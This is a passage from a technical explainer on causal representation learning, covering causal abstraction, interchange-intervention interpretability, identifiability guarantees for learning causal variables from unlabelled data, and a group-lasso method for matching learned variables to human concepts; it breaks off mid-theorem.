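
T₁ is the contribution of the known concepts. T₃ is the part of the hidden concept's contribution that the known concepts can recover. T₂ is positive if these two contributions push the answer in the same direction, and negative if they push it in opposite directions. Frustration lowers accuracy mainly through T₂.

They then ran two tests on real data. In one, a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, without a concept for sentiment intensity. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, without a concept for a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two in both tests. The evidence is fairly weak, since the p-value was 0.0488 each time, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

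The measure uses similarities, so it cannot show that one concept causes another, but it can help us spot a causal arrow that does not belong. For example, moving toward one pole along the Earth's surface takes you farther from the other, but diving below the surface brings you closer to both. Someone who had only seen the surface might wrongly think that getting closer to one pole causes the distance from the other to grow.

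### Whether the picture shows the value

An encoder has access only to the picture, so it can recover all the causal variables only if different values always lead to different pictures. In mathematical terms, the mixing function f must be injective:

$$f(G) = f(G') \;\Rightarrow\; G = G'$$

Rajendran and colleagues make this assumption and describe it as standard. A single concept requires only the weaker assumption that two identical pictures have the same value of that concept, even if the scenes they show differ in something else that the camera cannot see.

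The colour of the back of the block fails this test. A network that has to output a colour can only predict it from other things in the picture, as the bird classifier did with a hidden tail. The variable then depends on those other things, which breaks the no-mixing condition. More labels do not fix this, because the picture does not contain the information.

### Causal abstraction

Total cholesterol groups together changes that have different effects, but not every coarse concept has this problem. Describing a lamp as bright or dim, without giving its exact power, is enough if every bright setting has the same effect on the outcome someone wants to predict, such as whether a camera can focus.

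The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise by comparing a detailed causal model L with a coarse one H. It uses two translations. One, τ, turns a detailed state into a coarse state, such as "60 watts" into "bright". The other, ω, turns a detailed intervention into a coarse one, such as "set the lamp to 60 watts" into "make the lamp bright". Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, state the requirement as

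$$\tau(\text{Solve}(L^{I})) = \text{Solve}(H^{\omega(I)})$$

Here L^I is the detailed model after an intervention I, and "Solve" gives the states that satisfy the model's equations. We can draw the same requirement as a diagram:

$$\begin{array}{ccc}
\text{detailed intervention} & \xrightarrow{\;L\;} & \text{detailed outcome} \\
{\scriptstyle\omega}\downarrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle\tau} \\
\text{coarse intervention} & \xrightarrow{\;H\;} & \text{coarse outcome}
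\end{array}$$

Two routes lead from the top left of the diagram to the bottom right. We can work out the detailed outcome in L and then simplify it, or simplify the intervention first and then work out its outcome in the coarse model H. If both routes always give the same answer, the diagram commutes, and H is an abstraction of L.

For total cholesterol, the diagram does not commute. Setting LDL to 1 and HDL to 0 makes the total 1, and so does setting LDL to 0 and HDL to 1. The coarse model has to give the same answer for both, but the average heart disease scores are 2 and −1. If both kinds of cholesterol had the same effect on the heart, the two averages would be equal.

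In that case, the sum could even be a better causal variable than its parts. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is the sum of two variables plus noise, and some actions change both variables. A person who treats such an action as a change to only one variable makes wrong predictions, but thinking only about the sum avoids this error because it makes no difference which variable changed.

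However, the standard definition of abstraction excludes this useful sum, and it can also allow a model that gives wrong predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues take a variable that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and rewrite it as two binary digits, so that 1 becomes 00 and 2 becomes 01. The two digits are independent and the diagram commutes. But setting the number to 1 sets both digits to 0. If we treat this as an intervention on the second digit alone, we expect the first digit to be 0 half of the time, but it is always 0. We can use causal abstraction to check whether two models agree, but we still have to decide which actions in the world correspond to interventions in the detailed model. If we use an even more detailed model to decide this, we have to make the same decision for that model.

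### When the network lacks an arrow

Jørgensen and colleagues regard neural networks as an exception to this regress, because a programmer can set any internal number directly and the network's structure shows which numbers depend on which. We can therefore ask whether the network's own causal model matches a person's.

Marconato and colleagues show that every variable in a network can match a human concept even though the causal links between the variables differ from those in a person's model. In their example of heated metal, the person's model has an arrow from temperature to colour. The network has a variable for each but no arrow between them, as happens when an encoder computes both directly from the picture.

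Heating the real metal changes both the network's temperature variable and its colour variable, but raising the temperature variable inside the network leaves the colour variable unchanged. The two routes through the diagram lead to different results, so neither the network's model nor the person's model is an abstraction of the other.

Editing only the temperature variable could mislead someone who wants to know how the network would treat hot metal. They would get its output for metal that is hot but has not changed colour. To avoid this, they would have to change the colour variable too, or add a causal model that updates colour when temperature changes.

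When a concept such as the block's position takes up several learned variables, two encoders might store it in different coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues found that interventions keep their meaning if we transform each concept's group of variables in any invertible way and reorder the variables, provided that we keep track of which ones belong to which concept. They also proved that no larger class of changes preserves that meaning for every abstraction built on those groups.

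Mixing variables from different groups can cause problems even if it loses no information. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two yes-or-no variables for separate concepts, and a second encoder stores x₂ along with a number that records whether the two differ:

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

Setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting one variable to a fixed value. The person also needs both y₁ and y₂ to work out the first concept.

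The result supports editing whole groups, because a single number within a group can mean different things in different encoders. In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits of whole groups from one trained autoencoder to another, and the edits still had roughly their intended effects.

### Finding a concept in the network's computation

A concept can be readable from a network's internal activity even if the network doesn't use it. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, tests whether the network uses the concept by changing the activity and checking for the effect the concept should have. The method starts with a guess about the steps the network takes.

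In one test task, the network receives four items and has to say whether the two pairs agree: both pairs equal, or both unequal. A reasonable guess is that it first works out whether the left pair is equal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that the variable "left pair equal" may occupy.
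2. Rotate the layer's activity into new coordinates, since the variable may be spread over many neurons.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and copy the chosen coordinates from the second run into the first.
4. Rotate the activity back, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the one that the guess predicts.
5. Adjust the rotation to make the answers agree more often, and then test it on new pairs of inputs.

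For example, both pairs might be equal in the first input, so the correct answer is yes, while the left pair is unequal in the second. If the copied coordinates carry the variable "left pair equal", the network should now answer no. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test swaps that give the predicted answer.

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network. The assumptions are that the set of possible inputs is countable, every layer keeps different inputs distinct, every layer can lead to every output, the steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the layers, and the network solves the task. Roughly speaking, the match is always possible because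 an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself, even if the network does not. The map can identify the input from the network's activity, compute what the algorithm would do, and select an activity that makes the network give that answer.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They replaced the rotation with a small invertible network and tested it on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task with two pairs, the score was still above 80%. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. The score was perfect for untrained models of every size, although only the two larger models learned the task.

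The choice of map also affected which layers seemed to contain a variable. With rotations, the score for "left pair equal" fell sharply in the third layer of the small network, but with the more flexible map it was close to perfect in every layer.

One could reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but their learned maps also did well on new test examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough to solve the problem.

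We could also allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this choice to which operations on a network should count as evidence of a causal abstraction. It reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, but mentions small recurrent networks that do have non-linear representations. If useful variables in larger models are also non-linear, a restriction to linear maps such as rotations will miss them.

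*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can mislead too, because some connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesized variable. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, but with careful checks for such false pathways.

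A high score is convincing only if the same kind of map does much worse on a network that cannot do the task. On the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model was fully trained, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start of training. Only the linear maps pass this test.

The objection also applies to the alignment map α. If α can combine all the learned variables in any way, it can construct a concept that the representation does not contain as a separate variable. A map that pairs each concept with one learned variable, or one group of variables, and fits a simple curve is much less able to do this.

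### Three concepts compared

The table applies the four conditions about the world to an object's hue, a review's sentiment and a statement's truth.

| Condition | Hue | Sentiment | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on one causal variable or group | Yes, if it means the colour of the paint | Doubtful: attitude, topic and style all affect it | No: it depends on both the text and the world |
| Has a well-defined change | Yes: repaint the object | Only if different rewrites have the same effect | No: someone can change the text or the facts |
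| Needs other concepts beside it | The colour of the light, if it varies | Intensity and sarcasm | The date and the place, for many statements |
| Shows in the data | Usually | Usually, but irony can hide it | Not from the text alone |

Hue is the easiest concept to treat as a causal variable, especially in computer-generated pictures, where it may be a single setting in the program that draws them. In photographs, a red lamp can make a white block look red, so a person has to decide whether "hue" means the color of the block's paint or the color the block appears to be.

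Sentiment, like total cholesterol, can be changed in several ways that may have different effects. An editor can make a review more negative by adding a complaint, removing praise or using stronger words. If these edits all have the same effect on an outcome, such as the number of stars a reader expects, sentiment can work as a coarse causal variable for that outcome. It may not work for another outcome, such as whether the reader finds the review funny.

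Truth cannot be treated as a causal variable in the text, because a sentence such as "The shop is open" can go from true to false overnight without any change in its wording. An encoder that receives only the sentence therefore cannot recover its truth. A language model could still have an internal variable for how plausible a statement is, and use it to choose an answer. Rajendran and colleagues assume, based on earlier experiments, that pretrained language models represent truth linearly, which is a claim about the network rather than the text. Swapping internal activity can test whether the network uses such a variable.

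The question of what counts as an intervention comes up again when the variable is the truthfulness of a model rather than of a sentence. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that developers could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback, or with constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Researchers do not agree on whether these are the same intervention. A causal theory of honesty would have to specify whether they are, and which of the model's other traits may change along with its honesty.

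## Learning the causal variables from unlabelled data

An encoder has to find the causal variables in the pixels before anyone can match them to concepts. The data is unlabelled in the sense that nobody has recorded the values of the concepts, but it can still include other information, such as the order of the frames in a video or a record of which object someone moved. Each method below relies on a different kind of extra information, which affects how exactly it recovers the variables.

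### Why photographs alone are not enough

When position and colour were independent and followed standard bell curves, a network could store their scaled sum and difference instead. The reason is the form of their joint density:

$$p(g_1, g_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(g_1^2 + g_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance of the point (g₁, g₂) from the origin, and a rotation by any angle θ preserves that distance:

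$$M_1 = G_1\cos\theta + G_2\sin\theta, \qquad M_2 = -G_1\sin\theta + G_2\cos\theta$$

The scaled sum and difference correspond to an angle of 45 degrees, but every other angle works too, so infinitely many encoders fit the data equally well.

If the mixing is linear, the ambiguity arises because the variables follow a bell curve. Moran and Aragam explain that independent variables with other distributions do not keep their distribution when rotated, which removes the ambiguity. But if the mixing is nonlinear, the ambiguity exists for every distribution. Suppose that position and colour are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can stretch each one separately until it follows a bell curve, take the scaled sum and difference, and squeeze the two results back into the range from 0 to 1. The new numbers are again independent and evenly spread. A block with position 0.50 and colour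 0.84 becomes the pair (0.76, 0.24). If someone moves the block to position 0.84 without repainting it, both numbers change, and the pair becomes (0.92, 0.50).

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent variables cannot in general be recovered after nonlinear mixing. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement. For any set of two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible functions mix every variable into every other without changing their joint distribution. The proof covers only independent variables, but they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

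Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods meant to produce disentangled representations and seven datasets of simple images. The random seed and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify these models without the true values of the variables. They suggest that the task may still be possible, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit, and argue that researchers should state which structure they rely on.

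### How exactly a method can recover a variable

Researchers describe the strength of a guarantee by the differences that can remain between the learned variables and the causal ones. For the block photographs, the main cases are:

- **Permutation and scaling.** The variables come in an unknown order, each in its own units. For example, M₂ might be three times the colour minus one.
- **Permutation and one-variable transformations.** Each learned variable still depends on one causal variable, but through any smooth invertible curve, such as the cube of the colour.
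- **Blocks.** As in a block-wise match, a group of learned variables contains all the information about a group of causal variables and nothing else.
- **Mixing with causes.** The learned variable for light may also contain some of the block's position, because position affects light.

The matching step only has to fit a straight line in the first case, but a curve or a function of several variables in others. Except for the results on finite samples, all the guarantees below assume unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly.

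### An auxiliary variable

One way to rule out rotations is to record something else along with each photograph, such as the time, the photo session, or a class label. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, used such an auxiliary variable, u, to give the first proof of identifiability for a variational autoencoder. They call their model iVAE.

It assumes that the causal variables are independent once we know u, but that u changes their distributions. Suppose that position and colour both have a variance of 1 in the first session, and that in the second session someone moves the block around more, so that position has a variance of 4. The covariance of the scaled sum and difference is

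$$\text{Cov}\left(\frac{G_1+G_2}{\sqrt2},\, \frac{G_1-G_2}{\sqrt2}\right) = \frac{\text{Var}(G_1)-\text{Var}(G_2)}{2}$$

The covariance between the sum and difference is 0 in the first session but 1.5 in the second, so requiring independence within every session rules them out as the latent variables. If only the averages change between sessions, the covariance stays at 0 and the sum and difference remain possible. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when normally distributed variables change in mean but not in variance, the data cannot rule out such a rotation.

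The proof also requires at least nk + 1 different values of u, where n is the number of causal variables and k is the number of parameters u controls in each one's distribution. The changes between these values must be sufficiently different. For example, three variables whose means and variances both change require seven sessions.

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X \mid M)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(M \mid X, u)\,\|\,p(M \mid u)\big)$$

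averaged over the photographs. The first term rewards the network for rebuilding the photograph from M. The second penalises it if the distribution of M that the encoder infers from the photograph, q, is far from the distribution that the model expects for that session. An ordinary variational autoencoder has the same objective, but it expects the same distribution for every photograph.

If at least two parameters of each variable's distribution, such as the mean and the variance, change with an observed variable u, iVAE recovers the variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. In a simulation with five variables and 40 segments, the average correlation between true and learned variables was above 95%, while three autoencoders that didn't use u failed to recover the variables.

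*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that requiring independence given u is restrictive. This rules out the case where the lamp on the table makes position and light correlated within every session. The published version of the iVAE paper also extended the guarantee to discrete observations, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

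### Sparse effects of actions and time

Video offers another way to separate the variables, because most things in a scene affect only a few others. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2021) describes a scene with a tree, a ball and a robot that someone steers by remote control. The causal variables are the horizontal positions of the three objects, and the only data are the images and the commands.

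A command directly affects only the robot. But if a network stores the sum and the difference of the robot's and the ball's positions, the command changes both, so there are two arrows from the command to the learned variables instead of one. The method, DMS-VAE, therefore looks for a representation with as few arrows as possible. It trains a variational autoencoder together with a model that predicts the variables in the next frame. Switches in this model turn each arrow on or off, and training penalises each arrow that is on.

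The 2021 theory requires the true graph of effects to meet a condition that lets the method tell the variables apart. If the graph meets it and each variable follows a bell curve with a fixed variance around its predicted value, the method recovers the variables up to permutation, scaling and a shift. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to other distributions, for which the method recovers the variables up to permutation and a separate transformation of each variable. It also drops the condition on the graph. Without that condition, some variables can stay mixed, and the theory predicts which ones from the true graph. For example, if every command moved the robot and the ball together and nothing else distinguished them, the method could not separate the two. The paper also replaces the penalty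 with an upper limit on the number of arrows, which is easier to tune.

Sparsity helps only if the true system is sparse. Suppose two objects influence each other equally, so that each one's next position is 0.5 times its own position plus 0.3 times the other's, plus noise of equal size. This takes four arrows. But the sum of the positions depends only on 0.8 times the previous sum, plus noise, and the difference only on 0.2 times the previous difference, plus noise, so describing the system by its sum and difference takes two arrows. A method that prefers fewer arrows would choose these, which are the wrong variables. The extended paper uses systems of this type to show that independence given the past is not enough to identify the variables.

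DMS-VAE also assumes that variables do not affect each other within the same frame. Lachapelle and colleagues consider this reasonable if the frames follow each other quickly enough, since no effect travels faster than light. For the block and the lamp, though, the effect travels at the speed of light, so no ordinary camera could capture the block's movement and the change in brightness in separate frames.

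### Video with a log of interventions

CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) also learns from sequences but needs a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step. For the block, the record might be "colour, nothing, position, colour". It does not have to include the new colour or position.

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) describes the training as a two-stage process. The network first learns a representation that contains enough information to rebuild the images, then learns which parts of it belong to which causal variable. If someone repaints the block, the part for position should still follow its usual dynamics from the previous frame, while the part for colour should depart from its own. Like DMS-VAE, CITRIS assumes that variables do not affect each other within a frame.

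The method learns a block of variables for each causal variable it can distinguish in the log. This suits a concept like position, which takes several numbers to describe. If two causal variables always change together in the log, they end up in the same block.

Fokkema and colleagues removed interventions from the matching step, but a pipeline that uses CITRIS for the first step still needs someone to intervene and record the targets in a log. If the log uses names such as "colour", it also provides some of the matching, because it shows which block responds when someone changes the colour. A count of the human effort should therefore include keeping the log as well as labelling the concepts.

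### Separate datasets from different interventions

Some interventions can be used without a log or a video. For example, a laboratory might have one set of ordinary photographs, another taken while someone controlled the light with a dimmer, and a third taken while someone controlled the position. The photographs aren't paired across sets, so the method has to compare whole distributions.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) considers interventions that hold one variable at a fixed value. An autoencoder first learns to rebuild the images, which preserves the information but leaves the variables mixed. A second map then transforms the learned variables, and training penalises it unless one of its outputs is constant in each interventional dataset. When this map is linear, one intervention per variable is enough to recover the variables. For images, the map is a neural network,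 and recovery improved when each variable had datasets with several different fixed values.

Other methods let the variable keep varying. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but lets it take random values, as when someone sets the dimmer at random. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence, as when someone fits a weaker bulb. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves that two hard interventions per variable are enough for perfect recovery, even with nonlinear mixing and arbitrary causal relations. The method does not require knowing which two datasets involve the same variable.

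Soft interventions generally give a weaker result. Suppose a network's learned variable for the light also contains a little of the position. A hard intervention on the light makes the true light independent of position, so any dependence that remains in the learned variable exposes the error. Under a soft intervention, the true light still depends on position, so finding that the learned variable does too doesn't reveal the error.

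### Several views of one scene

The most direct comparison uses two observations of the same scene, such as photographs from before and after a change, or recordings from two sensors that detect some of the same things.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention on at most one variable. The noise in every other variable has to stay the same, which lets the method handle effects like that of the lamp. Suppose the light on the block equals 10 minus its position, plus noise. At position 3 with noise of 0.5, the light is 7.5. If someone moves the block to position 5, the light falls to 5.5. Both variables have changed, but the noise in the light is still 0.5, so the network can attribute the whole change to the movement.

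Brehmer and colleagues therefore train a variational autoencoder to store the noise terms rather than the causal variables. For each pair, the network infers which noise term changed and keeps the others the same. It also learns a function that turns the noise terms into the causal variables. An earlier version of their model learned an explicit causal graph along with the variables, but training could get stuck on a wrong graph because each is hard to learn without the other.

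The pairs provably determine both the graph and the variables, up to permutation and one-variable transformations, if the interventions are hard and every variable is the target in some of the pairs. The proof relies on the target's new value being independent of everything in the old scene. If a learned variable mixed the target with something else, it would still carry information about the old scene, so the two distributions would not match.

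Data like this are hard to collect outside a simulator. Between two real photographs, the daylight may change or the camera may shift a little, so the noise is no longer the same.

The guarantee is weaker if two sensors share only some variables. Training brings the two representations of the same scene as close together as possible while keeping them informative. Yao and colleagues explain that this recovers the shared variables as a group. For example, if a colour camera and a depth sensor both detect the block's position but only the camera detects its colour, the shared part contains the position.

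### What the methods have in common

Yao and colleagues argue that many of these methods look for the part of the representation that stays the same between certain observations. What stays the same depends on the data. With two views of a scene, the values of that part are equal. With separate datasets, an intervention does not change the distribution of any variable that is not downstream of it. In a sequence, variables that nobody intervenes on keep the same distribution given the previous frame.

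Under the training objective, the selected part of the representation must then have the required property and retain all the information about the variables it is supposed to recover. Without the second requirement, a network could output zero for every photograph, which never changes but contains no information about the variables. Yao and colleagues prove that meeting both requirements recovers the unchanged variables as a block, provided that mixing in any other variable would break the property.

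The variables that change are generally not identified, but they become identifiable if they are independent of the unchanged ones and the encoder loses no information. We therefore usually need several comparisons to isolate a single variable. If one pair of sensors shares position and colour and another pair shares colour and light, the information common to both shared blocks is the colour.

By the paper's count, the principle covers 30 earlier results. It does not cover the proofs developed from auxiliary variables, so iVAE remains a separate case.

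It also implies that the changes between datasets need not be interventions. To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated three variables in a chain, where the first affects the second and the second affects the third. They replaced the second variable's values with new random ones but left the third depending on the old ones. This is not a valid intervention, because changing the second variable should affect the third. A standard interventional method still recovered the first and third variables well, explaining about 86% and 87% of their variance, but only about 7% of the second's, as the theory predicts.

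This makes the methods easier to use, because they work with any change that has the right pattern. But recovering the variables is therefore not evidence that the changes in the data were interventions. Learning the causal graph still requires causal assumptions.

The table compares the sources of information. The last column shows whether the method's theory allows one variable to affect another at the same moment, the way the block's position affects the light.

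| Extra information | Recovered up to | Same-moment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable (iVAE) | Permutation and one-variable transformations | No |
| Sparse effects (DMS-VAE) | The same, or partly mixed, depending on the graph | No |
| Sequence with known targets (CITRIS) | One block per distinguishable variable | No |
| Two unpaired hard interventions per variable | Permutation and one-variable transformations | Yes |
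| Pairs from before and after an intervention | Permutation and one-variable transformations | Yes |
| Sensors that share some variables | One block of shared variables | Yes |

### How many observations the first step needs

Guarantees that assume unlimited data leave open how many photographs a user has to collect. Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024) gave the first answer for interventional data in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. They allow any causal relations between the variables but assume that the mixing is linear, X = BG, where B is a matrix. Their method uses one ordinary dataset and, for each variable, one dataset in which a soft intervention changes that variable. The method works even if the user does not know which dataset belongs to which variable.

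The method compares the slopes of the log density in the ordinary and the interventional data. In a causal model, the density is a product with one factor per variable, and an intervention on the light changes only one of them:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(g) - \log p(g) = \log q(g_{\text{light}} \mid g_{\text{position}}) - \log p(g_{\text{light}} \mid g_{\text{position}})$$

The right-hand side does not contain colour, so its slope in the direction of colour is zero, and the slopes differ only in the directions of the light and its direct cause, position. Because the mixing is linear, the same pattern appears in the observed data as a small set of directions, which the method uses to find how to undo B.

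Each variable comes out mixed with its direct causes at most. To get within an error of ε of this result, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

$$N = O\left(\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)^4\right)$$

samples per dataset. Halving the permitted error multiplies this number by 16. To find which variables are upstream of which others, the corresponding number is O((log 1/δ)⁴).

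These formulas don't show the effect of the number of variables, n. The full bounds grow with the square of n for the variables and the fourth power for the graph, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also depend on how clearly the signal stands out from estimation noise. In simulations with three, five and ten variables, Acartürk and colleagues found that this separation between signal and noise shrinks exponentially as n grows. If that continues, the bounds become very large even for a moderate number of variables.

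Needing one dataset per variable is another drawback, and it is unavoidable if each intervention changes only one variable. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) instead lets each intervention hold several unknown variables fixed, and shows that the number of datasets then only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of variables.

Their condition is that for every two variables, some dataset fixes the first but not the second, and another fixes the second but not the first. With four interventional datasets, we can fix each variable in a different pair of datasets. There are six such pairs, so four datasets are enough for six variables. Ten datasets are enough for 252 variables if we fix each variable in a different set of five.

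The method recovers B one column at a time. When an intervention holds a variable fixed, that variable contributes no variation, so its column of B disappears from the covariance of the resulting dataset. The method first counts how many directions of variation different combinations of datasets share, to work out which variables each intervention fixed. Then, for each variable, it takes all the datasets that leave the variable free and finds the direction of variation they share. The condition ensures that there is exactly one such direction, which is the variable's column.

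This recovers the variables up to permutation and scaling. The average error in a column of B is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}}$$

In this bound, n is the total number of samples, p is the number of measurements in each observation, and r is the largest number of variables that any dataset leaves free. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving the error requires four times as many samples, compared with 16 times in the earlier result. The method can also recover the exact causal graph if the effects are strong enough to detect, but this requires ordinary data at two noise levels.

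The better rate comes with stronger assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that the causal relations and the mixing are both linear, that the interventions fix their targets completely, and that B keeps the variables' contributions reasonably distinct. The earlier method allows nonlinear causal relations and soft interventions, so it remains useful where these assumptions fail.

Neither result applies directly to photographs, because a camera does not mix variables linearly. Moving a block twice as far does not change each pixel by twice as much. Acartürk and colleagues leave general mixing functions to future work. Lee and colleagues also note that Fokkema and colleagues simplify the analysis by assuming the decoder is already known. So although the matching step needs few labels, an unlabelled dataset is needed as well, and these results do not determine how large it must be for images.

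## Matching variables to concepts with a linear estimator

The second step starts with n labelled pictures. For each one, the encoder supplies d learned variables and a person supplies d concept values. Fokkema and colleagues assume that the encoder has fully succeeded, so that each concept depends on exactly one learned variable:

$$C_i = T_i(M_{\pi(i)}) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here π(i) is the index of the learned variable that matches concept i, the function T_i converts that variable into the concept, and ε_i is noise in the labels. The alignment map α consists of the pairing π and the d functions T_i. If the pairing were known, each T_i could be estimated by an ordinary regression with one input. It is harder to find the pairing from labelled pictures alone, without changing anything in the scene.

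A simple method is to correlate every concept with every learned variable and look for the highest values. Fokkema and colleagues use this as a baseline. It has no guarantee and can't handle a concept that spans several learned variables. Their own method regresses each concept on all the learned variables at once.

### From labels to scores

A linear regression can fit curves if it receives suitable inputs. The method therefore replaces each learned variable m with p numbers computed from it, called its features and written φ(m). With p = 1, the only feature can be m itself, which makes the conversion a straight line. With p = 3, the features could be m, m² and m³, which allow any cubic curve. Fokkema and colleagues also use splines, which are smooth curves made of several pieces, and random Fourier features, which are waves with random frequencies. More features can fit more shapes, but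 they make the conversion harder for a person to read.

Next, the method shifts and rescales the features of each variable so that they have a mean of zero, a variance of one and no correlation with one another. This puts all the learned variables on the same scale, whatever units the encoder happened to use. The model for concept i is then

$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \varphi(M_j)^\top \beta_i^j + \varepsilon_i$$

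where β_i^j is the list of p coefficients for the learned variable M_j. Only the list for the matching variable should differ from zero.

With 100 learned variables and ten features each, every concept has 1,000 coefficients. Ordinary regression has no unique solution with fewer than 1,000 labels. The group lasso, a form of regression with an added penalty, uses the knowledge that most of the coefficients are zero. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

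$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\Big(C_i^{(\ell)} - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\varphi(M_j^{(\ell)})^\top\beta^j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sqrt{p}\,\sum_{j=1}^{d}\|\beta^j\|$$

The first term is the average squared error over the labelled pictures, indexed by ℓ. In the second, ‖β^j‖ is the length of a list of coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty uses the length and not its square, it can set a list to exactly zero, and it always removes all p features of a variable together. An ordinary lasso penalises each coefficient separately, so it could keep m² from one variable and m³ from another.

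The effect is easy to calculate when p = 1 and the learned variables are uncorrelated in the sample. Suppose an ordinary regression of the block's position on three learned variables gives the coefficients 0.95, 0.04 and −0.03. With λ = 0.1, the group lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by half of λ, or 0.05, stopping at zero, which gives 0.90, 0 and 0.

The length of each estimated list is the match score for its concept and variable. Three concepts and three learned variables give a table of nine scores.

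### Forcing a one-to-one pairing

The scores for the block photographs might look like this:

| Concept | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Light | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Colour | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If we pick the highest score in each row, we match both position and light to M₁ and neither to M₂. This mistake is plausible with few labels because the lamp makes light depend on position.

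Fokkema and colleagues instead choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \|\hat\beta_i^{\pi(i)}\|$$

Pairing position with M₁, light with M₂ and colour with M₃ gives a total score of 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.7 = 2.05. Swapping M₁ and M₂ gives 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.3, and the other four pairings score 1.2 or less. The first pairing scores higher than the swap because matching M₁ with position instead of light raises position's score by 0.8 and lowers light's by only 0.05.

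Ten concepts can be paired with ten variables in 3,628,800 ways, but standard algorithms for this assignment problem find the best pairing without trying them all. Their running time grows with the cube of d.

The assignment step depends on the units of the concepts. Rating light from 0 to 20 instead of from 0 to 1, for example, might multiply its scores by 20, so that its row becomes 10, 9 and 2. The correct pairing then totals 10.6 and the swapped one 10.8, so the method selects the swapped one. Putting all the concepts on a common scale first avoids this.

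Requiring a one-to-one pairing can also turn one mistake into two. Suppose the only concepts are position, which should match M₁, and light, which should match M₂. Position scores 0.5 for M₁ and 0.45 for M₂, while light, through bad luck with the labels, scores 0.9 for M₁ and 0.1 for M₂. Picking the highest score for each concept gets position right and light wrong. The best one-to-one pairing gets both wrong, because it matches light to M₁ and leaves only M₂ for position. The constraint helps when the wrong scores are lower than the right ones elsewhere in the table.

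### The error theorem

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the estimated coefficients are close to the true ones if the penalty is strong enough and the learned variables correlate only weakly. They adapt a theorem from *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity* (Lounici, Pontil and colleagues, 2010). The original theorem covers regressions with any number of relevant groups, while the matching problem has exactly one relevant group for each concept.

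The condition on correlations uses a number a > 1. For any two different learned variables, the correlation between features in the same position (the first feature of each, the second of each, and so on) may be at most 1/(14a). The correlation between features in different positions may be at most 1/(14ap). With one feature per variable, only the first limit applies.

The penalty has to be at least four times the level

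$$\lambda_0 = 2s\,\sqrt{\frac{p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)}{np}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the label noise, log is the natural logarithm, and δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. This level follows from how strongly pure noise can appear to correlate with the features. More labels make such accidents smaller, hence the division by n, while more variables give more opportunities for them, hence the d inside the logarithm. The formula also tells a user how to adjust the penalty. With four times as many labels, for example, it should be half as strong.

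Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 1 − δ/d, every list of coefficients for concept i satisfies

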